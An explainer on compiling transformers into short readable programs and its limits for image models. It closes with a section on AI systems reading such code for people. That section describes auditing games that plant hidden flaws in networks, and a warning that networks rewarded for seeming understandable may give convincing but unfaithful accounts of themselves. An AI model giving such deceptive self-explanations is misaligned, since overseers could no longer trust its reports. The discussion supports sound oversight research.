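The method first translates the whole network into a programming language whose instructions match a transformer's operations of comparing positions, collecting information from the ones that match, and transforming the result. The translation is exact if one scaling step in the network can be replaced by multiplication. It is also extremely long, and one four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines. This is because a transformer's first layer has to compare symbols and positions in every combination, and each later layer also has to compare everything that the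 earlier ones produced.

The second step removes whatever makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces tables of learned numbers with standard operations such as "find the same symbol" or "look one place back". This shrank the 16-million-line program to three lines. The network's task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and the shortened program does this by counting each symbol and picking the one with the highest count.

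Another program sorts numbers by repeatedly looking for the smallest number larger than the current one. A third checks strings of brackets nested at most four deep. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open. One line of the sorting program is still a small learned function rather than ordinary code, and the researchers worked out what it does by trying it on examples.

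They counted a program as successful if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The networks had trained on strings of fewer than 50 symbols, and the researchers also tested them on strings of up to 150. Among the tasks where at least one network handled the longer strings, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and on nine of the fourteen formal languages, such as the bracket language. It failed on the six tasks where no network handled the longer strings.

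Huang and colleagues conclude that the failed networks probably use tangled shortcuts and contain no short program. That may be right, but the method also failed on five languages despite a capable network, so a failure doesn't prove it. The 90% standard is also fairly loose. A program could meet it and still miss all of a network's rare mistakes, which an engineer may care about most.

The main obstacle for recognisers is the task. Counting and sorting have short solutions that people already knew, so the researchers could recognise them in the results. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular jobs. ImageNet's photographs are varied too. The method is also hard to apply to photographs because it labels the rows of its tables from a fixed list of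 symbols, and a patch of a photograph can look different in more ways than any list could hold.

In vision, the closest equivalent is still Olah's hand-written curve detectors. In later stages of recognition, some jobs may reduce to a few lines of code while others need a long table of cases.

### Code that only an AI system can read

If the code were long, AI systems could read it for people. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's hope of turning a network into code that might be as large as the Linux kernel, but faithful and understandable. Hubinger adds that very capable networks may use concepts that are clear but foreign to people, and that a reader with help from AI might still follow them.

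The value of such an explanation depends on which of its conclusions people can check. Suppose an AI system reads all the code and reports that the recogniser labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Anyone can test this with a few photographs, without doing the difficult work of reading the code.

A report that the recogniser has no such flaw is harder to check, because a person can try thousands of photographs and still miss the rare combination that causes a problem. People would have to rely on the AI system's record on cases where they already know the answer. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that could provide such cases. One researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps by adding the rifle mistake, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. An AI system that found nearly every planted flaw would deserve some trust, though less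 for flaws unlike the planted ones.

Another check would be to give the explanation to a second AI system that had never seen the network, and ask it to write a recogniser from the explanation alone. If this recogniser gave the same labels as the original on new photographs, including the same mistakes, the explanation would be faithful for pictures of that kind. People would have to make sure the explanation didn't contain a disguised copy of the weights. They could also ask for the part about one category and test it separately.

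Hubinger also warns that if developers reward a network during training for looking understandable, it may learn to produce a convincing account that doesn't match what it does. People who can't read the whole account would find this hard to notice. It would be safer to keep some of the checks out of training, so that the network can't adapt to them.

A good AI reader could be enough for someone who wants to know why one husky was labelled a "transverse flute". It could point to a few lines of code, and the person could change them to see whether the label changed. An engineer could use the same reader to search for faults, but would have to trust that it had found them all. A scientist who wanted to understand how recognition works would gain the least, unless the AI reader could also teach them the parts that matter.
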